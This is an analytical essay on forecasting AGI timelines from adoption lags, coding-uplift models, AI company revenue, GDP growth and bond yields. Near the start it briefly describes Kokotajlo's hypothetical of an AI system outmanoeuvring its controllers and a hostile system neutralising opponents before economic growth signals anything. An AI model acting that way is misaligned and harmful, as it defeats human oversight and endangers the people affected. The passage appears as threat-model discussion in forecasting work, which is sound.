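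He describes a scenario in which an AI system as capable as a person costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The system is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, so the economy barely changes, but it is clever enough to outmanoeuvre the people trying to control it. In another scenario, businesses take years to install AI, while a hostile system only has to neutralise its opponents.

Kokotajlo also cites European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output did not accelerate clearly until around 1850. Faster growth would therefore have become clear about 150 years after the balance of power had shifted. Estimates of world output in 1700 are rough, and one episode cannot establish how often power shifts before growth accelerates. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such comparisons and does not claim his arguments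 are conclusive.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about the likely order. He expects developers to turn AI into products much faster than with earlier technologies, so that each generation speeds up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appears. The disagreement is partly about the adoption lag. Growth gives some warning if the lag is shorter than the time between generations of AI, and little or none if it is longer.

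The case for an economic definition is strongest when the decision is about the economy. A finance ministry planning pensions or taxes needs to know when output and wages will change, and it can't get that from the date of a coding milestone. GDP also covers useful work that nobody thought to include in a test. Companies can train a system to do well on a benchmark without making it useful, but producing 10 percent growth that way would be much harder.

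Growth is also an imperfect test of AI. China's economy grew by more than 10 percent a year for much of the 2000s without AGI, and an economy can grow that fast for a year while recovering from a deep recession. A usable criterion has to specify whose growth counts and for how many years. It should also cover the case where AI causes a catastrophe first, since growth might then never reach the threshold even though the technology had arrived.

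For questions about safety, Kokotajlo's objection is convincing. It needs only a serious chance that people lose control of AI before growth speeds up. Even if a forecast of 10 percent growth in 2050 is correct, people could lose control of AI in 2030.

### Two forecasters who agree about 2030

Two hypothetical forecasters expect AI to be able to do 90 percent of the economy's tasks in tests by 2030. Both think that using such a system everywhere would eventually multiply output by ten, and that output would grow 2 percent a year without it. They disagree only about what happens after 2030.

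One forecaster expects developers to need a year to make the system reliable and cheap enough to sell. After that, the forecaster expects its use to follow an S-shaped curve, starting at 1 percent and taking ten years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Output rises a year later than use, while firms reorganise. The other forecaster expects developers to need five years, use to take thirty years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and output to lag use by five years.

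To take growth from 2 to 10 percent, AI has to add ln(1.10/1.02), or about 0.076 in logs, to output in a year. At time t, its contribution is

ln(10) × (4.39 ÷ T) × share × (1 − share)

where T is the number of years in which use rises from 10 to 90 percent. With T at 10, growth reaches 10 percent when about 8 percent of the possible use has happened. With T at 30, use grows more slowly and has to reach about 34 percent.

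| | Short delays | Long delays |
|---|---|---|
| Capability in tests | 2030 | 2030 |
| Years until reliable and cheap enough | 1 | 5 |
| Years of spreading use | 5 | 27 |
| Years for reorganisation | 1 | 5 |
| Growth reaches 10 percent | 2037 | 2067 |

The two forecasters agree about AI research, but their dates are 30 years apart. About 22 years of the gap come from different assumptions about adoption, and four each from reliability and reorganisation. If both learned that the capability would arrive in 2027 instead, both growth dates would move by three years and the gap would stay the same.

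A long delay can also keep growth from ever reaching 10 percent. If the eventual gain is threefold, the forecaster who assumes short delays expects 10 percent growth in 2039. The forecaster who assumes long delays expects growth to peak at about 6 percent, because the same gain takes so long to spread. By Nadella's definition of AGI, this second forecaster would have to say that it will never arrive, even while accepting that AI will be able to do nearly everything in 2030.

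A five-year delay for reliability is plausible but not certain. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers assess AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. Success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, AI will complete most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030, though only to a standard of "minimally sufficient quality". If a piece of work consists of five such tasks and errors are independent, all five would succeed 53 to 86 percent of the time, so a firm would still need someone to find the failures.

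The example assumes that AI stops improving in 2030, which makes the lag look more independent of capability than it is. Better systems would raise the eventual gain and could also help firms install them, so the second forecaster's date would be earlier. Someone who expects very fast AI progress therefore has some reason to expect shorter delays.

### Event, lag or AI progress

The events in the table of current forecasts are all defined by what AI can do, sometimes at what cost, and none requires firms to adopt it. The adoption lag therefore explains few of the gaps between the dates, except perhaps where respondents misread the question about occupations or where the Forecasting Research Institute's panel takes time to agree. It becomes important when these dates are compared with a date for faster economic growth.

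| Comparison | Gap | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Every task and every occupation, AI Impacts | 56 years | Wording of the event, perhaps with some adoption lag |
| Weakly general and first general AI, Metaculus | 4 years | Event |
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland in April 2026 | 2 years | AI progress |
| AI better than top experts in the AI Futures Project's forecast, and AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's | About 20 years | Mostly AI progress |
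| The two hypothetical forecasters | 30 years | Lag |

The fourth comparison shows the most important disagreement. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as hard as beating 90 percent of professionals in every non-physical occupation. But Lifland and colleagues give the first a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, while the panel's experts give the second about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows AI down, and it made its forecast later than the panel did. Each difference can explain part of the gap, but neither is likely to explain two decades. Even a certain ten-year pause would move a median of about 2028 only to about 2038.

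Forecasters also disagree about events that have a clear test and don't depend on people adopting the technology. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

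The August model of the AI Futures Project shows what such a disagreement can consist of. In its simplest version, the benefit of AI to programmers grows exponentially until AI can do the coding alone. If uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, the time left is

doubling time × log2((uplift of an automated coder − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On those estimates, the automated coder was 5 × log2(19) months away, or 21 months.

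| Inputs | Time left | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The AI Futures Project considered all these alternative values. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range that Kokotajlo took from METR's study, and the faster doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate the benefit. None of these values moves the date beyond 2029. A forecaster who expects an automated coder in the 2040s has to reject the exponential trend, for example by arguing that the last few coding tasks are much harder to automate than the rest.

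Forecasters who keep their definitions fixed can still change their minds quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised this to 75 percent. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. By November, all the AI Futures forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

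The main reason for the change was a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7. Their August model had put the chance of an effect this large by November below 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. They then used several other methods, and most of these also gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

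The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from evidence about the same company over the same few months. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the logarithm of that speedup, which matches the 1.7 figure, AI's part ranges from 1.2 to 2.4 times. At the low end, AI's effect would equal the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues use for May in one version of their model, and there would be little sign of acceleration since then. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the news urgent, and they say the modelling may contain errors.

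Critics of short timelines sometimes confuse the pace of AI progress with the pace at which society changes in response. HotNews quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, as saying that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require many more practical skills in the complicated real world, and that enormous inertia will delay complete social change. Only the point about skills is an objection to the forecast of AI progress, since a company could automate its own research while most of society stayed as it was. Inertia would be a good reason to doubt a forecast of 10 percent economic growth soon afterwards.

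## Using revenue, growth and interest rates as evidence about timelines

Some forecasters use economic data to estimate when AGI will arrive. They look at how much AI companies earn, whether national output is growing faster, and what interest rates investors demand on long-term government bonds. These figures are easier to observe than progress inside an AI laboratory, but they depend on many things besides AI capability.

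### Extrapolating revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two methods of estimating when an automated coder will arrive, one extrapolating coding uplift and the other extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI company. It had previously relied on time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives two reasons for wanting alternatives: nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, and forecasters disagree about how much the time horizon trend will steepen.

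For the revenue method, the forecasters fit a curve linking the company's annual rate of revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. They then guess how much the leading company will be earning when an automated coder first exists, and estimate when the index will reach the matching score. If the guess were 15 times today's revenue, the index would have to rise by

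15 × log10(15) = 17.6 points

At the recent pace of 15 points a year, that would take about 14 months, or 21 months if a shortage of data centres slowed the pace to 10 points a year. The model can account for such a slowdown because it links revenue to capability rather than directly to the date.

The curve leaves out other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers, so the forecasters adjust for these by judgement. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expect growth to slow soon and assume it will be five- to sevenfold.

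The weakest step is guessing what level of revenue corresponds to an automated coder. A comment under the AI Futures Project's April update suggests watching for AI coding revenue that seems on track to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. But competition could keep the price of AI's work far below the wages it replaces. If AI did all of today's programming for a tenth of what engineers earn, its revenue would reach only a tenth of that threshold.

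Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for an automated coder. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters acknowledge they may have been biased towards their existing views. They give uplift the most weight. The summary of Lifland and colleagues' November forecast lists no methods that use revenue.

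### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

| Company and period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.6 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion, annualised | Unnamed sources |

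Anthropic's figures are the more reliable because they come from its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for investors in its share sale. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in such a filing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the quarterly results, and *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (Mint, 2026) gives the total for 2025.

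OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the quarterly figure to a person familiar with OpenAI's presentation to investors, and adds that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

Annualised revenue needs particular care because definitions differ. The AI Futures Project multiplies the last month's revenue by twelve, so one unusually good month has a large effect. OpenAI instead adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. By that measure, OpenAI was earning $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook for the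 quarter.

Recent revenue growth rates vary widely by period. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter, which would multiply it by about 36 if sustained for a year, and 47 percent in the third, which would multiply it by about 4.6. Its actual rise over the year to the third quarter was about twelvefold. OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled over the same year, and the two companies' combined revenue grew between five- and sixfold. Part of Anthropic's growth may therefore reflect customers choosing it over OpenAI, which is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving.

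### How the assumed growth rate changes the date

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. The time until it reaches a threshold is

years = ln(threshold ÷ 68) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The next table counts from mid-August 2026, the middle of the quarter. The thresholds are illustrative and do not come from the AI Futures Project.

| Yearly growth in revenue | $300 billion a year | $1 trillion a year | $3 trillion a year |
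|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | April 2027 | October 2027 | April 2028 |
| Sevenfold | May 2027 | January 2028 | July 2028 |
| Fivefold | July 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| Threefold | December 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| Twofold | October 2028 | July 2030 | February 2032 |

The projected date for revenue to reach $1 trillion varies by only three months within the assumed range of fivefold to sevenfold annual growth, but it is more than two years later if revenue only doubles each year. Uncertainty about the threshold also matters more when growth is slow. A threshold ten times higher adds about 17 months if revenue grows fivefold each year and about 40 months if it doubles.

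These calculations assume a constant growth rate, although growth has just slowed sharply. Anthropic's third-quarter growth, measured in logs, was 43 percent of its second-quarter growth. If growth kept shrinking by the same ratio each quarter, revenue would level off at about $90 billion a year and reach none of the thresholds. Two quarters are far too few to establish a trend, though, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth is likely to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

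Anthropic attributes part of the slowdown to lower prices, so it does not necessarily mean that AI is improving more slowly. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them growth would have been about 52 percent. The company also says it had more demand than its computing power could meet.

Revenue growth can slow while research speeds up. In the month that Anthropic reported slower sales growth, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast earlier because METR estimated that the company's research had sped up. A company may use better AI in its own research long before selling it, and computing power that serves customers isn't available for experiments. Revenue is more useful for checking whether commercial demand is keeping up with a forecast than for measuring what the newest systems can do.

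### Revenue as a source of computing power

Revenue also affects how fast AI progresses, because it helps pay for the chips that companies use for research and training. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion, or 58 percent of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has consistently operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute".

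Money does not immediately remove that limit. About $5 billion of the quarter's computing power came from short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. This was the main reason Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. To secure cheaper capacity, it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, of which roughly $448 billion is due before December 2030.

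The payments due by then average about $107 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current revenue. If the company keeps spending 58 percent of revenue on computing, revenue growth of about 50 percent a year would cover them. The AI Futures Project assumes far faster growth. At 50 percent a year, Anthropic's revenue would reach $1 trillion only in 2033, so the company could meet its commitments and the revenue method would still give a much later date for an automated coder.

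OpenAI could less easily withstand slow sales. It has around $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade. Paying for them evenly over four years would cost nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualised revenue. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of that quarter, which would cover quarterly losses of that size for about three years but not the full commitments.

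Investors can cover the gap for a time. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale, and OpenAI is still raising money, although it recently cut the size of its latest round. AI progress therefore need not slow as soon as revenue does, but it then depends on investors' confidence, which a disappointing model can damage. Hindustan Times attributes much of OpenAI's recent sales slowdown to the weak reception of GPT-6.2.

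The companies that build the data centres need financing too. Shetti and Basil, in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, quote a warning in Anthropic's filing that some suppliers depend on outside finance or credit support. If that money disappeared or became more expensive, the computing power Anthropic has contracted for could arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all. A forecast that extrapolates recent computing growth to 2030 therefore assumes that lenders will keep financing that growth.

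### The argument from weak growth

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others argue that systems close to human level would already have a visible effect on output. An AI that could do an ordinary office job would need no recruitment and little training, and a firm could run as many copies as it could pay for. US workers earn well over $10 trillion a year, while Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $108 billion a year worldwide at their third-quarter rate. On this argument, firms would be buying far more AI if it could do their employees' jobs, so the systems must lack abilities that benchmarks don't measure.

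The argument is stronger when based on revenue instead of GDP, because firms pay for AI before they reorganise and before statisticians measure the result. The shortage of computing power is a partial objection, since Anthropic can't sell work that it has no chips to run. But if AI could replace an engineer and was in short supply, customers should be willing to pay close to an engineer's wage for it. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts are hard to reconcile with that, although competition for customers may explain some of them.

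None of this rules out rapid future progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz lists Patel's update as one of several towards shorter timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. Someone can think that today's AI lacks important abilities and still expect developers to add them within a few years.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has suggested that economic growth could stay at its existing rate of about 2 percent a year even after AGI arrives. Steady growth already depends on a succession of new technologies, and AI may be the next one without raising the overall rate. Information technology, for example, supplied most of US productivity growth in the late 1990s, but total growth stayed below its rate in the decades after the Second World War. If Karpathy is right, GDP would be a poor test of whether AGI exists, because it would grow at about the same rate either way.

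### How much flat statistics should change a forecast

Bayes' rule makes this disagreement easier to examine. Let p be the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. If a is the chance of seeing that evidence when the hypothesis is true, and b is the chance when it is false, the new probability is

p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI close to human level in most office work already exists. US productivity growth has not accelerated, and they would expect to see that 95 percent of the time if such AI did not exist.

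| Expected delay before AI affects output | Chance of flat figures if such AI exists | Probability after seeing flat figures |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 3% |
| Short or long, with equal probability | 50% | 12% |
| Long | 90% | 19% |

The flat figures nearly refute the hypothesis if delays are short, but they lower its probability only from 20 to 19 percent if delays are long, because flat figures are then almost as likely if the AI exists as if it doesn't.

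A chance of about 90 percent is reasonable for someone who expects slow adoption. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten discuss a forecast with even odds that AI will do half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of AGI. If the chance is the same each year, the odds of reaching that level within the first two years are only 13 percent. Productivity could respond before AI did half the jobs, but the earlier calculations suggest that a modest response would take several years to detect.

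The flat figures are also evidence about the length of the delay for someone who is unsure of it. If they began with even odds of a short or long delay, and later became certain that near-human AI already existed, the figures would raise their probability of a long delay from 50 to 90 percent. The same statistics can therefore lead one person to doubt AI's abilities and another to doubt that firms adopt new technology quickly.

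Flat figures are even weaker evidence about when future AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and thinks flat figures in 2026 are 90 percent likely if AGI will arrive by then and 95 percent likely if it won't. Seeing flat figures in 2026 lowers the forecast to 39 percent. Flat figures would be much more informative in, say, 2035 if AI had been able to do most office work cheaply and reliably for five years.

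### What interest rates should reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates partly reveal whether investors expect transformative AI. If people expect to be either much richer or dead later, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) summarises the argument as implying that long-term real rates should rise in either case.

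The usual formula comes from someone deciding whether to spend a dollar now or save it for a year. They value an extra dollar less when they consume more. In the standard model, its value is proportional to consumption^(−θ), where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. They also discount the future at a rate ρ, their impatience. Saving and spending are equally attractive when

consumption today^(−θ) = e^(r−ρ) × consumption next year^(−θ)

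Taking logarithms gives the rule

r = ρ + θ × g

where r is the real interest rate and g is expected growth in consumption, both continuously compounded. With impatience at 1 percent, θ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If everyone were certain that growth would be 30 percent a year, it would be 31 percent.

Investors who think explosive growth is possible but uncertain would demand much less. At a rate of 3 percent, an inflation-adjusted bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth $40.70 today. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that people will be so rich by then that another $100 is almost worthless to them. The bond's price falls by about a fifth, to $32.50, and its yield rises to 3.7 percent. A 20 percent chance of extinction has the same effect.

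A belief that would transform most people's plans raises the 30-year yield by only about 0.7 percentage points. If investors raised their estimate of the chance from 5 to 10 percent, the yield would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. An ordinary change in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide a rise that small, so economists have looked at shorter periods around AI news.

### Bond yields around model releases

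*What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that yields on 10-, 20- and 30-year US government bonds fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, typically by more than 0.1 percentage points. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) adds that yields on corporate and inflation-protected bonds also fell, and that yields stayed lower for weeks.

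The simplest reading is that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or saw extreme outcomes as less likely. The paper's conclusion, quoted by himaginary (2025), in *市場は転換的なAIを信じているのか?*, a Japanese economics blog, also allows for greater uncertainty about future consumption. People who are less sure of their future income save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. If growth varies randomly around its average with standard deviation σ, the rule becomes

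r = ρ + θ × g − θ² × σ² ÷ 2

A fall in yields alone cannot show whether expected growth has fallen or σ has risen. With θ at 1, a yield 0.1 points lower could mean either that expected growth has fallen by 0.1 points a year or that σ has risen from 2 to about 5 percent while expected growth stayed the same.

In a newer version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) conclude instead that investors may take the possibility of transformative effects seriously. They cover 30 releases by four laboratories from November 2022 to December 2025 and use a crowdsourced forecast to judge whether each release was good news about the pace of AI progress. Yields again fell, mainly around releases that brought good news.

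This makes it less likely that investors were simply disappointed by the new models. But yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument implies. The results are better evidence that bond investors react to AI news than that they expect explosive growth, and the results do not indicate when AGI will arrive.

The fall in yields has other possible explanations. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether it must reflect lower growth expectations. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests that AI encourages precautionary saving and improves expectations about public finances. If investors think AI will raise tax revenue, they may expect the government to borrow less, and so accept a lower yield even while they expect faster growth.

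The tests also have limits. Thirty releases are a small sample, although Andrews and Farboodi use statistical methods suited to small samples. Investors often know that a model is coming, so its release may contain little news. Over several weeks, bonds also respond to inflation figures and central banks. The 2025 version covered 17 releases. If each had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, the total fall would have been 1.7 points, yet long-term US yields were higher at the end of 2024 than at the start of 2023. Either the falls faded or something else more than offset them.

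### Other reasons for rates to move

Building data centres can raise interest rates even if AGI never arrives. AI companies and their suppliers compete with other borrowers for savings, and Anthropic and OpenAI together have made more than $1.6 trillion of commitments. Government deficits have a similar effect. Higher long-term rates are therefore weak evidence that investors expect AGI, unless economists can separate these influences.

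The argument about growth concerns the return on safe bonds, so it also matters which interest rate rises. Shetti and Basil report that record borrowing for data centres, chips and other infrastructure has widened the gap between yields on technology companies' bonds and yields on safer bonds. That gap measures the extra return investors want for lending to technology companies, and it could widen because investors fear AI will disappoint.

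Bond prices may also be a poor measure of the beliefs of people who follow AI closely, because those people own a small share of the world's wealth. In a simple version of the model with θ = 1, the market price reflects the wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs. If investors with 1 percent of all wealth gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance within 30 years and everyone else gave it none, the average would be 0.5 percent, and the 30-year yield would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points.

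The believers could in principle move the price much further by borrowing heavily to bet against long-term bonds, but lenders limit such borrowing, and the believers might have to cover losses for years before others came to agree with them. The bet is also unattractive if they expect a catastrophe, since they wouldn't live to spend the winnings. Those who expect AI companies to become very profitable can buy the shares instead. Anthropic's shares were trading 45 percent above their listing price in early December, but investors may be hoping for higher profits at one company without expecting the whole economy to grow faster.
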